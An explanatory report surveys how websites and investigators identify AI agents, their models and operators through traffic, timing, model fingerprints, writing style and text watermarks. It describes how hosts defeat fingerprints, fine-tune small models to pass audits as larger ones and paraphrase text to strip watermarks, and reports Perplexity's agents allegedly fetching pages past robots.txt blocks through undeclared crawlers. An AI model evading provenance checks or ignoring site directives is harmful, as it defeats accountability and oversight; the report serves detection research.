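
Someone who does not control the website can still learn which agent a person is using. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the encrypted traffic between users and 50 custom GPTs, which are specialised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can create, in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Encryption hides what the messages contain but not their size or timing. A GPT that makes images, for example, sends a short description, pauses while it generates the picture, then sends a large burst of data.

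Their classifier, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short time slices and counts the packets and the amount of data in each. In a closed-set test, where all the traffic came from the 50 agents, it identified the right agent 86.7% of the time, with a median F1 above 0.85. The median F1 for those 50 stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added agents the classifier had not seen. This drop is smaller than one would expect from the model-recognition study below, perhaps because custom GPTs do such different jobs.

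The observer has to be on the user's local network or along the route to the AI provider, like someone on the same Wi-Fi or the user's internet company. The shoe shop could not run the test, because it sees only the agent's requests to the shop, not the user's conversation with ChatGPT. The test also assumes that the observer can separate that conversation from the user's other traffic, and that the user talks to one agent at a time.

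Zhang and colleagues then guessed users' occupations from the agents they used over time. In a test with 49 people, the top three guesses out of 12 categories included the right one 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for three random picks. This is a serious privacy risk, but it does not solve the shop's problem, because the observer already knows which traffic belongs to the same user.

### Recognising the model

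Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website could tell which model an agent was using. They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, on two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. Their classifier used 41 features of the agents' actions and timing, but no headers or IP addresses.

The highest F1 the paper reports is 0.96, for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. The hardest model to recognise, a small version of GLM-4.6V, scored 0.45 on one of the shopping sets.

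Most of the information was in the timing. Models differ in how long they wait before acting and in how much that wait varies. The classifier needs a fair number of actions to detect these differences. Its average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, such as clicks and key presses, 0.56 after 50, and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete visits. An agent that goes straight to a known pair of shoes and buys it may leave too short a record for the classifier.

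Identifying the model also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the average F1 was about 0.97 with two candidate models and fell to 0.78 with all 14. Many more than 14 models could visit a public website, each in several harnesses.

Changing the harness had the largest effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in both Browser Use and Midscene.js. A classifier trained on one harness scored about 0.8 when tested on the same harness, but only 0.10 to 0.21 on the other, where random guessing would get about 0.17. The classifier had learned how a model behaves in a particular harness, and these two give the model different inputs and different ways to act. Midscene.js shows it only a picture of the page, while Browser Use also gives it the page's text.

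Training on visits from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The table gives the average F1 scores for this and the other changes the study measured. The tests used between 3 and 14 models, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable.

| What changed after training | Score without the change | Score after the change | Score after training on data that included the change |
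|---|---|---|---|
| The task, on the same website (14 models) | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The website (14 models) | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | Not tested |
| The harness (6 models) | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| The agent's instructions (4 models) | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.89–0.96 |
| The software serving the model (3 models) | Not given | 0.83–0.84 | 0.94–0.97 |

The low scores across websites suggest that two websites could not simply swap classifiers, because a model that Amazon could recognise might look quite different on Wikipedia. The signature held up much better when the software serving the model changed, though this test had only three models. The study did not vary the processor type or server location, either of which could affect the timing.

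### When someone disturbs the signature

An operator might try to hide a model by changing its behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two kinds of change, one of which was adding random delays. A classifier trained on ordinary visits became much less accurate as the delays grew, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of its accuracy on all four task sets. The retrained classifier relied less on timing and more on the agents' actions, such as where they clicked and which keys they used.

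The other change gave every model the same browsing routine in its instructions. This lowered the original classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on visits with the new instructions raised it to 0.96, so the models were no harder to tell apart once the classifier had examples of the new routine. A classifier trained on both kinds of instructions scored 0.91 on the new ones and 0.89 on the old.

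The recovery depends on having the right examples. Fitting the classifier takes about three seconds, but collecting all the visits took about three days and $2,890 in model fees. That is little time and money for a site owner who can run the same agent in the same way. But if an operator has changed the agent privately, the site owner does not know what to imitate, and visits from the real agent arrive without labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues acknowledge that private or frequently changing instructions may increase the amount of data needed. The published tests show that these changes do not remove the signature, but a real site owner might take much longer to catch up than the researchers did.

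### Models the classifier has not seen

Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran an open-set test, in which they left one model out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could tell that the omitted model's visits came from something unfamiliar. Most models scored above 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

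Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was in the classifier's training data, but when it was left out, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets. The classifier rated its visits as more familiar than visits from models that were in the training data. A model that is easy to tell apart from known candidates can therefore still be mistaken for one of them when it is new. If the shoe-buying operator switched to a newly released model, the shop might confidently attribute the visits to the wrong model.

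The researchers suggest that a website could use a warning about an unknown model as a reason to collect more data and add the model later. This seems a reasonable way to keep a classifier up to date, since a false warning does little harm, but the scores are too low to support a decision about a particular customer.

### Recognising a returning operator

None of these four studies tested whether a website could link one operator's visits over time. Lugoloobi and colleagues started a fresh browser for every visit and trained a classifier to identify the model. *FP-Agent* and MARK trained theirs to identify products. The researchers were in effect the only operator of every agent, so their data can't show how much two operators of the same agent differ.

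For most agents, the difference may be small. Suppose a shop gets 50,000 visits a week and 2% of them come from the same browsing agent running the same model. A perfect classifier would narrow the search to 1,000 visits but couldn't tell which operator made each one. If the banned operator made 10 of them, a new visit from that agent would have a 1% chance of being theirs. The shop could combine the match with other evidence, such as a delivery address, but blocking every match would also refuse 990 visits from other customers.

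People are easier to follow by their browsing habits than agents are, because many of an agent's habits come from software that other operators also use. Kang and colleagues cite research on more than 150,000 people over two years, which found that individuals' browsing habits were highly distinctive and changed only slowly over months.

An operator who wrote a private harness or used very unusual instructions might be easier to recognise, because both affect behaviour and nobody else would have them. The results on harnesses and instructions make this plausible, but they also suggest that the operator's visits could look quite different after a change of task. A test would therefore have to follow real operators as their agents' tasks change in ordinary ways.

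### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare and Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, disagreed publicly about who was behind millions of web requests a day. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors not to fetch certain pages. Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had used this file to disallow it and had blocked its declared crawlers, the programs it openly uses to fetch pages.

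In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe a test by Cloudflare. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay away and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave detailed information about their content. In the same test with ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler obeyed robots.txt and made no further attempts to crawl the sites.

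According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity's declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day. When websites blocked it, they received other requests labelled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these a day across tens of thousands of domains. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses and networks kept changing. Cloudflare says it could still recognise the crawler with machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish the signals or an error rate.

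Perplexity rejected this account in a reply that Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, quoted on 5 August. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) says that Cloudflare confused Perplexity with other customers of BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity says it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase and had nothing to do with the rest of the 3 to 6 million. It also says that its agents fetch a page only when a user's question requires it, which it considers different from crawling. As Fast Company Middle East notes, Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. It argued that a website that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

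Both sides may be partly right. Cloudflare's test domains are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to visit, because the domains were new and hard to find, and Perplexity's answers contained what was on them. Perplexity's reply does not address this test.

The total of 3 to 6 million requests is less certain because Cloudflare had to recognise the same crawler on websites where it had not run the test. If Cloudflare was recognising BrowserBase's browsers instead, it would have counted requests from every BrowserBase customer as Perplexity's. By Perplexity's figures, at most 1.5% of the requests came from Perplexity. Neither company published logs that would settle this, and both had a commercial interest in the answer because Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots and Perplexity needs access to websites.

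If Cloudflare is right, the signature persisted while an operator changed its browser name, IP addresses and networks. Perplexity's account would mean that the persistent signature belonged to BrowserBase, a browser service with many customers. Cloudflare added the signature to a rule that its customers can use to block AI crawlers, so if Cloudflare was mistaken, the rule would also have affected BrowserBase's other customers.

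## Fingerprints of the underlying model

A website that has learned to recognise a model by its clicks and pauses may fail to recognise it when the model runs in a different harness. A model fingerprint is a more direct test that uses a model's weights, or its answers to chosen questions, to show whether it is a known model or derived from one.

Researchers developed most of these tests for copyright disputes, in which the owner of a model suspects that someone else is running a copy. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) mentions two cases from 2024. In one, outsiders questioned a model called Llama3-V and found that it derived from another team's model. Llama3-V's developers had not credited the other model, and they eventually withdrew their own. In the other, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online, which turned out to be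 a private model that a company had shared only with early-access users.

### Weights and answers

An investigator who has a copy of the weights (white-box access) can compare them directly with those of a known model. Two models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they give similar answers. Fine-tuning, or further training, usually leaves much of the original pattern of weights in place. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which weight-based methods were nearly perfect at recognising derived models.

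An investigator with black-box access can only send questions and read the answers, which reveal much less about the weights. Shao and colleagues compared several methods on 149 model versions, allowing each black-box method 200 queries per model. At a 1% false-positive rate, their own black-box method, ZeroPrint, detected 36.6% of the derived models, and four older black-box methods detected between 23% and 33%. A white-box method that compares the models' internal activity detected 63.4%.

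ZeroPrint replaces a few words in a question with similar ones and measures how the answer changes. A single artificial neuron illustrates the reasoning. Its output is *Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*), where *X* is the input, *W* the weight, *K* a constant and *f* a curved function. The function *f* can reduce large differences in *W* to small differences in *Y*. The neuron's sensitivity to its input is *Wf*′(*WX* + *K*), where *W* also appears outside *f*′ as a multiplier. Under simplifying assumptions, Shao and colleagues prove that the sensitivity carries at least four times as much information about *W* as the output does. A language model combines a vast number of such neurons, so the proof doesn't predict how well the test will work on one.

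Some fingerprints are natural: they come from regularities left by ordinary training, so an owner can look for them in a model that is already public. Others are implanted by training the model to respond in a particular way before its release. One scheme, EditMF, adds information about novels that don't exist. The owner can later ask a suspect model to name the main character of one of these novels, and an unrelated model is unlikely to give the right name.

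### Counting the matches

Many black-box tests consist of a list of queries, each paired with the response expected from the known model. The investigator sends the queries, counts the matching responses and compares the count with a threshold chosen in advance.

Suppose there are 20 queries and an unrelated model has a 0.05 probability of matching each one. On average, it would match one of the 20. The suspect model matches 8. The probability that an unrelated model would do at least this well is

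P(8 or more matches) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 8 to 20 ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. The suspect can therefore fail 12 of the 20 queries and still be very unlikely to have matched by chance. This matters because a modified copy will often have lost part of its fingerprint. The result also leaves room for a wide search. If an investigator tested 1,000 unrelated models, the chance that any of them would reach 8 matches is only about 0.3%.

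The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Suppose the 20 queries are five questions, each worded four ways, and a model that matches one wording always matches the other three. Eight matches then require only two coincidences out of five, which would happen about 2.3% of the time. The calculation also depends on the 0.05 being correct. If the true probability is 0.15, an unrelated model will get at least 8 matches about 6 times in 1,000, roughly 2,000 times as often as in the original calculation.

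Both problems are realistic because models learn from much of the same public text. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) cautions that unrelated models may give identical answers to natural questions for this reason. Even many matching answers are weak evidence if most models would give them.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, measured how often unrelated models match instead of assuming a figure. Their method, LLMPrint, uses 300 prompts, each designed so that the original model slightly prefers one word to another, such as "apple" to "pear". The score is the share of these preferences that the suspect model has too. They ran the prompts on 13 unrelated models and set the threshold at

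τ = μ + 1.64σ

where μ is the average score of the unrelated models and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much their scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of unrelated models should exceed this threshold. In the main black-box tests, at most 1.5% did. However, the unrelated models in each test all derived from the same four original models, so the rate could be different for a model from another family.

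### Survival under ordinary changes

People often fine-tune a model for a particular job, or quantize it (store its weights less precisely) so that it needs less computing power, without trying to hide which model it is. Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on nearly 700 public models that other people had derived from five originals. Using only the models' answers, it recognised 87% to 96% of those with further training and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the original.

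The models it missed had often lost much of their ability. Those derived from Mistral-7B, for example, lost an average of about 22 percentage points on whichever of three standard tests showed the largest drop. This suggests that a change large enough to remove the fingerprint often makes the model worse, although the losses were smaller in models derived from the other originals.

LLMPrint's results look much better than ZeroPrint's, but LLMPrint requires far more access. The investigator must have the original model's weights to design the 300 prompts, and must then send each prompt 100 times, or 30,000 queries in all. The two studies also tested different sets of models.

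An operator can also change a model's answers without changing the model. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, might tell it to act as a medical assistant and refuse other topics. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models with 18 such prompts. To identify the model behind a service, the method asks the service and 27 candidate models a question that suits the service, such as one about comparing products if the service is a shopping assistant. It also asks the candidates to continue the service's answer from partway through, and asks both the service and the candidates a follow-up question. It then picks the candidate whose answers are most similar overall to the service's.

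With three opening questions, AdaptPrint identified the right model 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint. AdaptPrint's top five candidates included the right model in 92.1% of cases. With only one opening question, its accuracy was between 56% and 66%. Its accuracy was about the same when Li and colleagues varied the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are. They also tested it on two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, with six sampling settings each, and it identified the original model in 8 of the 12 tests.

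Those are closed-set results, but AdaptPrint can also return "none of these" if the best candidate has only a small lead over the next. Requiring a larger lead made it better at rejecting unknown models, but also made it reject more correct matches.

Implanted fingerprints vary widely in how well they survive changes to the model. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that modest fine-tuning completely erased Chain&Hash, a scheme that trains a model to give a fixed reply to each secret question. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which spreads related facts through the model's knowledge, held up better. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning and that they still worked after quantization. Both papers present new methods, so their authors had an interest in a favourable comparison.

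### A host who wants to evade the test

Whoever runs the suspect model (the host) can modify its weights and also control which queries reach it and which answers leave it. Nasery and colleagues tested ten black-box fingerprinting schemes against a host who knew how each scheme worked but not the secret queries. The attacks fell into four classes: suppressing the expected response, recognising that response, recognising the query, and learning a statistical pattern shared by many responses.

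For eight schemes, the best attack defeated every fingerprint query. The best attacks defeated 94% of queries for EditMF and 65% for a scheme that uses a keyed statistical signal in the text. In most cases, the model kept at least 90% of its usefulness on standard tests. Chain&Hash and several other schemes in this group had been presented as robust, based mainly on tests with ordinary changes.

These figures depend on how strict the check is. FPEdit, another implanted scheme, was among the eight that the attack defeated 100% of the time. When the owner accepted the expected reply anywhere in the answer, instead of only at the start, the attack defeated about 90% of queries and reduced the model's usefulness by about 10%. A looser check makes evasion more damaging to the model's usefulness, but it also increases the risk of matching an unrelated model.

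The paper's abstract overstates the 65% result by describing the attacks as completely bypassing all ten schemes. In that test, about 35 of every 100 answers still carried a signal that would appear by chance in only 1 of 100. An owner who combined all 100 answers would have good evidence if the answers were reasonably independent. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries could strengthen the test and call the scheme a promising direction.

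Hu and colleagues gave evaders three levels of knowledge about LLMPrint. They started with modified versions of Llama-3-8B that the test had correctly recognised, then tried to remove the fingerprint by training them further.

| What the evader knew | Share of models LLMPrint still recognised |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the shared opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
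| Only the general method | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 96.7% because they consider the attacker in the middle case stronger than a realistic one. But their paper gives the settings and the opening instruction, and their code is public, so anyone who used LLMPrint as published would get a result closer to the 16.7%. An owner could choose a different instruction and settings and keep them secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check an accusation based on the test.

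White-box fingerprints seem harder to remove. *SELF* (2025) tested a weight-based fingerprint against an evader who knew exactly which parts of the model the fingerprint used. The fingerprint stayed close to the original even after enough fine-tuning to make Llama2-7B significantly worse. Nasery and colleagues tested chat models, but did not test white-box methods or the kind of model that usually runs an agent, which uses tools or reasons at length before answering.

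They recommend that fingerprint queries look like ordinary questions and that the expected responses not stand out in the model's probabilities. They advise against relying on exact memorised replies and recommend independent fingerprints, so that discovering one does not expose the rest.

Some 2026 schemes answer the objection that fingerprints depend on a few fixed replies. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions in characteristic ways on certain subjects, then looks for this pattern across many answers. It recognised the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, with no false matches among the unmarked models it tried. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) recovers an owner's signature from the meaning of a model's answers. The signature survived fine-tuning, quantization, merging with other models and changes to the questions. Neither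 result shows that a fingerprint would survive a host who knew the scheme and tried to remove it.

Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint by having a second model rewrite the incoming questions and, separately, by adding noise to the suspect model's word choices. The fingerprints remained similar to the originals, scoring between 0.87 and 0.91 out of 1. The researchers tested only two models this way and did not report how many copies the method would still detect.

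### Passing one model off as another

A host may also want a fingerprint to match the wrong model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a service that charges for a strong model but secretly runs a weaker one. They fine-tuned small models to imitate larger ones and tested the imitations with three existing fingerprint methods.

When the two models came from the same family, the imitation passed LLMmap 76% to 95% of the time and the other two methods 23% to 71% of the time. When they came from different families, it almost never passed LLMmap but passed another method more than 95% of the time. Rewriting the weak model's answers, without retraining it, succeeded at most 40% of the time.

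The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. The imitator also knew which method the investigator used and what kind of questions to expect. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption is fair because an audit must be public for others to trust it. Because one model can imitate another, a match can be false even when the test almost never confuses two models that aren't imitating each other. An investigator who relies on a match may blame a provider that never received a request from the agent.

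### Recognising a model by its writing

An agent that posts in a forum or emails customer service leaves text that an investigator can examine without questioning the agent. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave single texts to five language models and asked which model had written each one. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The five models had no web access and no list of candidates.

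| Model doing the identifying | Named the right company: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Named the right company: texts from the other eight | Named the exact model: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

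In their explanations, the identifying models associated GPT with hedged claims and short, quotable lines, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with piled-up adjectives and clichés. These habits vary more between companies than between one company's models. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 1 of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company.

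An answer of "Claude" can be unreliable despite the near-perfect scores for the three largest companies. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with Anthropic's reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for most texts by the two Kimi models before K3, so unfamiliarity with the company does not fully explain the mistake. If training on Claude's outputs does explain it, distillation can transfer style between companies' models, and an investigator who relies on style may name the wrong provider.

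Rewriting may also obscure the source, but most published tests cover only whether a person or an AI wrote a text, not which AI wrote it. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026), paraphrasing lowered the F1 score of a combined detector from 0.81 to 0.67, while the score of one of its components barely changed. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a different detector recognised AI text more easily after a Mistral model had paraphrased it, but it also wrongly flagged 76% of academic texts by people, so it may have been reacting mainly to formal language. Neither result shows how often the right company can still be identified after another model rewrites the text. The new wording might well point to the model that rewrote it.

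Style can come closer to identifying an operator when the operator writes the text. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a set of 15,136 anonymous reviews, written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. It named the reviewer of 55%. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On the public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right. It did best with people whose other writing it had probably seen in training, and almost never recognised unknown authors. Having an AI rewrite the text gave only partial protection, because the subject matter and ideas remained. An operator who writes messages for an agent to send could therefore be recognisable across any number of new accounts, but this depends on the operator's writing, not the agent's model.

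### From the model to the operator

The online shop from the earlier sections would struggle to use most of these tests, because it only sees an agent search for shoes, choose a size and pay, and has no ordinary way to ask it 20 questions. If the agent contacts customer service, the shop could ask a few. It could not send LLMPrint's 30,000 queries, but AdaptPrint's three opening questions require only six exchanges. Even those might fail, because Li and colleagues tested services designed to answer questions, and an agent instructed to buy shoes may ignore anything else.

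The operator can also switch models. Nasery and colleagues assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, which makes sense for a thief who wants to keep using a valuable stolen model. But an agent's operator may be able to rent a suitable replacement from another provider within minutes. The evidence on fine-tuning and quantization then does not apply, because the new model never had the old fingerprint. Some services also send different requests to different models automatically. Li and colleagues warn that this can make AdaptPrint less reliable, since the answers it compares may come from different models.

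If the operator keeps the same model, its fingerprint can persist through a change of account, card and IP address, but every other customer of a popular hosted model shares that fingerprint. Asking the agent more questions would make the shop more certain which model it runs on, but wouldn't help identify which of the model's customers is operating it.

A private fine-tuned version leaves far fewer possible operators, provided the test can distinguish it from the original. A model's owner could also implant a different fingerprint in each customer's copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the customer who received it. That customer might not be the agent's operator, because whoever leaked the copy may have given it to someone else.

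## Watermarks in an agent's text

Unlike a model's writing style, a watermark is deliberate, and someone with the provider's secret key can look for it in the text without questioning the agent. If the shoe-buying agent writes to customer service from a new account, with a new card and IP address, its message can still carry the same watermark as its earlier messages.

### Favouring part of the vocabulary

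A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that changes the scores just before the pick. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe the method and build on it:

1. Software combines the last few tokens with a secret key.
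2. It uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one. The split looks random and changes with the preceding tokens. The favoured share is γ, often one half.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every favoured token, and the model then picks as usual.

Setting δ = 3 multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token over an unfavoured one by about 20. If the model was equally likely to write "quick" or "fast" and only "quick" is on the favoured list, the chance of "quick" rises from 50% to 95%.

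To check a text, someone with the key repeats the first two steps at every position, counts the favoured tokens and calculates

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *g* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens checked and γ is the favoured share. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* favoured tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number. So z measures how far the count is above chance.

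For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. A count of 130 gives z ≈ 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 70,000 tries. A count of 106 gives z ≈ 0.8. Unmarked text reaches 106 or more about one time in five, so that count is hardly evidence of a watermark.

The formula treats every token as independent, but a repeated phrase produces the same favoured tokens each time. Luan and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens once and calculate the exact probability instead of z. Their detector recognised 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. It wrongly flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts.

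### How SynthID-Text differs

Adding δ makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is designed to avoid this. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes it as a tournament in which the model draws several candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities, a function seeded with the secret key scores them, and the highest-scoring candidate wins.

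Suppose a model would write "overcast" 90% of the time and "grey" 10%. In the simplest tournament, with two candidates, both are "grey" in 1% of draws. The candidates differ in another 18%, and "grey" wins half of those because its keyed score is as likely to be higher as lower. "Grey" therefore still appears 1% + 9% = 10% of the time. With a favoured list and δ = 3, it would appear about 22% of the time. The full method uses more candidates and several rounds.

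A detector recalculates the keyed scores and averages them over the text. In Ng and colleagues' tests, the average was 0.501 for unmarked text and 0.563 for marked text.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2026, and providers had until 2 December to make older ones comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found a text watermark at Google but none at Anthropic or OpenAI.

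| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Approved regulators, police, media, researchers, educators and some other groups; selected businesses checking their own output |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; API output only if the customer opts in | Researchers first |
| Google | Gemini output, as of November 2025 | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of November 2025 |

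Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermarked models and says the watermark may be unreliable on six older ones under some non-default sampling settings. The watermark also applies when Claude is used through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. An operator who moves an agent from Anthropic's API to one of these clouds gets a new account and key, but the agent's text still carries the watermark.

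OpenAI's system, textGrain, covers much less of what agents write. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that API customers anywhere can opt in. Text from an agent that runs on the API therefore has no textGrain watermark unless the operator opts in, and an operator who wants to avoid recognition has no reason to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

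Anthropic says that about 190 organisations signed the EU code of practice on marking AI content. Signing commits them to the code but doesn't show which of them have started to watermark text. Open-weight models are a harder case because the software that picks each token adds the watermark, and whoever downloads a model can run it with different software. Fingerprints differ in that owners train them into the model's weights. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, note that developers of open models cannot assume control over token selection after release.

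The shoe shop does not belong to any of the groups in the right-hand column, so it would have to persuade one of them, or the provider, to check a message. This restriction applies to text in particular, since OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for checking images and audio.

Even an organisation with access normally has to send its text to the provider and trust the answer. In VOW, which Luan and colleagues designed to fix this, the provider publishes a commitment to its key in advance, then helps check a text without seeing it and proves that it used the right key. The provider can refuse to answer but can't pass off a false result as genuine.

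### What the watermark names

A positive result points to whoever holds the key, normally the provider. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Like the fingerprint of a hosted model, the watermark can therefore survive a change of account but not a switch to another provider's model. Any Claude customer could have generated the watermarked text.

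A provider could identify customers by giving each one a separate key, or by encoding a customer number in the text. If a provider with a million customers used separate keys, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an unmarked text would match about ten customers by chance. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, the rate per key would have to fall to 1 in 100 million, which would require about 140 favoured tokens in the 200-token example.

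### Text that leaves little choice

A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have written something else. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". Adding δ hardly helps there. If the right token has a probability of 99.9% and is on the unfavoured list, a δ of 3 raises the combined probability of the favoured tokens from 0.1% to only about 2%.

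Short texts contain too few token choices for a watermark to be detected reliably. If 65% of tokens are favoured, the detection score is z ≈ 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 2.1 for 50. An email asking where a parcel is may well be shorter than 50 tokens.

A long program can still leave the model few choices. Suppose a 200-token program gives it a real choice at only 40 tokens. If 65% of those are favoured, and half of the other 160, the program has 26 + 80 = 106 favoured tokens, the count that gave z ≈ 0.8. A stronger watermark would be easier to detect but could damage the code. In Luan and colleagues' tests, a model solved 54.9% of programming problems without a watermark, 53.7% with δ = 2.5 and 50.0% with δ = 3.

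Tool calls, the structured commands that an agent sends to its harness, leave even less room for a watermark. To order the shoes, a model might output a product number, a size and a quantity in a fixed format, where each has only one right value. The shop does not normally see this text, because the harness turns it into a click or a web request. Some researchers have therefore tried to put watermarks in an agent's choice of actions.

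### Why the removal figures disagree

Two 2026 studies of SynthID-Text seem to contradict each other. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan report that paraphrasing removed the watermark in 58 of 59 cases. Ng and colleagues report that the most successful of their nine attacks removed it from only 14% of texts.

The 59 cases come from just six texts. Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens each, using an open-source version of SynthID-Text instead of Google's own system, and the detector recognised six (20%). They tried to paraphrase each text 15 times and kept the versions that stayed close to the original meaning, which left 59 paraphrases of the six recognised texts.

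The paper's detector counts a text as marked if it scores above 0.53, unmarked if below 0.47 and uncertain in between. The 24 texts it missed were all in the uncertain band. By the paper's percentages, so were about 56 of the 58 paraphrases that lost the watermark, so most of the "removals" were small drops from scores just above 0.53.

Ng and colleagues used longer texts and counted an attack as successful only if the score fell below 0.5. That standard is very strict, because about half of unwatermarked texts would not meet it. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score from 0.563 to 0.510, most of the way to the level of unmarked text, but the attack's success rate was only 11%. With a cut-off of 0.53, nearly all of those texts would have counted as successes. This comparison is rough because the two studies calculate the score slightly differently.

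Both studies also tested Unigram, a scheme with a fixed favoured list, where the effect of the threshold is clearer. Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if z fell below 0, and their best attack succeeded 23% of the time. The highest z among the attacked texts was 3.54, so the attack would have succeeded every time under Tamim and Khan's threshold of 4.

Gumma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The table gives their results for two models alongside those from the other studies.

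| Study and scheme | Texts | Counted as detected | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamim and Khan, SynthID-Text | 30 texts of 50 tokens | Score above 0.53 | 20% | 1 of 59 paraphrases of detected texts |
| Ng and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 100 longer texts | Score of 0.5 or more | 100% | 86% after the most successful attack |
| Gumma and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 500 news-style texts per model | 1% false positives | 99.8% and 100% | 11.2% and 7.8% after a full rewrite by an AI |
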